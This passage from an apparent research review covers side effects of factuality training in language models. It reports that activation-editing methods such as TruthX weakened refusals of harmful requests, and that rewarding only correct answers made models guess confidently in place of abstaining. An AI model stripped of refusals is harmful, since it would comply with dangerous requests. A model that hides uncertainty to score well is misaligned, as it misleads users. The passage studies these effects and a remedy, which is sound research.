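Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found another side effect of methods that edit activations. They applied inference-time intervention and TruthX to Llama 3 8B Instruct. Both methods improved its TruthfulQA results but made it comply more often with harmful requests that it normally refuses.

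Mildly steering the model along a single direction in its activations had little effect on factual accuracy or refusals. At the strongest setting, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, and the model complied with most of the harmful requests.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that some attention heads contribute to both false answers and refusals, so damping them to reduce falsehoods also weakens refusals. They identified heads involved in both and found that disabling them made the model refuse less often. This shows that the heads matter for refusing, but it is weaker evidence that the overlap explains the trade-off, because disabling any heads that support refusals should have the same effect.

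The researchers then tried to protect refusals during fine-tuning. Each training step changes the model's weights in some direction, g. They identified the directions associated with refusing and removed that part of the step:

g′ = g − (projection of g onto the refusal directions)

After fine-tuning on commonsense questions with this protection, Llama complied with no more harmful requests than before. Its average accuracy on seven reasoning and language tasks was 75.1%, compared with 76.4% for a similar method without protection. The side effect may therefore be avoidable with little loss of accuracy, although this test used commonsense questions rather than factuality training. Training can also make a model refuse more harmful requests, which may be why Chaduvula and colleagues' F-DPO model refused one that the ordinary DPO model had answered.

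### Rewarding only solved problems

Developers often improve a model's reasoning by giving it mathematics problems and rewarding right answers. Like accuracy on a benchmark, this reward gives no credit for "I don't know". Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how this training affects a model's responses to questions that have no answer in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.

After training on about 40,000 competition problems, four open models all declined fewer of a set of unanswerable word problems. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8%. Most of the models declined almost none after training, even though the prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

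To make problems unanswerable, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini remove or change a necessary detail. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. Without the words "starting with 1", several lists fit. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and reward "I don't know" for those. The table shows, in per cent, how often each model then declined unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and its average accuracy on five sets of solvable mathematics problems.

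| Model | Declined, usual training | Declined, with 10% unanswerable | Mathematics, usual training | Mathematics, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 94 | 52.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 9 | 99 | 53.4 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 16 | 35 | 49.4 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1 | 70 | 33.8 | 31.8 |

Training on unanswerable mathematics clearly affected how the models handled factual questions, and it also lowered their mathematical accuracy by two to four points on average. Part of that loss may come from faulty data, since rewarding "I don't know" on a solvable problem teaches a model to give up too easily. The researchers checked a sample and judged about 13% of o3-mini's changes to be incorrect, and some problems that a weaker model had altered could still be solved. Accuracy fell further with larger shares of unanswerable problems, and with half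 of the training set unanswerable, Llama's fell from about 36% to 25%.

The factual results don't establish that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, though Shi and colleagues interpret them that way. Nobody can say where all aliens are located, so the question tests whether a model can identify an impossible request, not whether it can distinguish facts it has stored from facts it hasn't. The researchers also didn't give the models factual questions that have answers, so a model that declined 99% of all factual questions would do just as well on this test.

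### Training on unfamiliar answers

In TruthRL's experiments, rewarding only right answers to factual questions had a similar effect. Llama's accuracy without documents rose from 32.1% to 36.7%, but it stopped abstaining, and its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3%.

Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers did worse, raising wrong answers to 75.2% and lowering accuracy as well. Wei, Yang and colleagues think that many of the reference answers were facts Llama didn't know, and that training on them encouraged it to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues had made this risk the subject of a 2024 paper, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

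The TruthRL comparison can't isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts, because the training also seems to have stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. When the team fine-tuned Llama on its own reasoning instead, wrong answers rose only from 53.1% to 56.8%. That method keeps the reasoning and also replaces unknown answers with "I don't know", and either difference could explain the smaller rise. With retrieved documents, fine-tuning on reference answers did raise Llama's accuracy, from 37.7% to 41.1%, but its wrong answers still rose by nearly five points.

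### What comparisons between models can show

Many people took OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in 2025, as a sign that better reasoning comes with more false statements. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on the two models for the claim that reasoning models tend to hallucinate more than non-reasoning models. That link weakened with OpenAI's next generation, as GPT-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini, mostly by abstaining more.

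The larger models differ less. On the four question sets in the TruthRL paper, o3 averaged about 67% right and 33% wrong, and GPT-5 about 65% right and 28% wrong. GPT-5 gave two to three fewer wrong answers for each right answer it lost. These results show that a reasoning model can guess less often than o4-mini did, but they don't show which change in OpenAI's training reduced the guessing, because the company changed much more than the reward for abstaining.

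Rankings of many models are even harder to interpret. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, models trained with more computing power knew more facts, and such models usually do better at other tasks too. Accuracy on factual questions and general skill will therefore tend to rise together, regardless of how factuality training affects either. Measures that reward abstention can rank models quite differently, since a very small model such as MiniCPM5-1B can have the lowest hallucination rate.

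The Qwen3 results include both kinds of comparison, so they show how a correlation between models can mislead:

| Model | Wrong short answers | Average of ten utility tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, rewarded for share of supported claims | 42.3 | 59.6 |

The untrained 8B model gives fewer wrong answers than the untrained 4B model and has a higher utility average. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the 8B model with this reward, its wrong answers fell by 18 points, but its utility average also fell, by two points. The trained 8B model still beats the untrained 4B model on both measures. If a company released the 4B model one year and the trained 8B model the next, outsiders would see both scores improve and could not tell from them that the factuality training had lowered the utility average.
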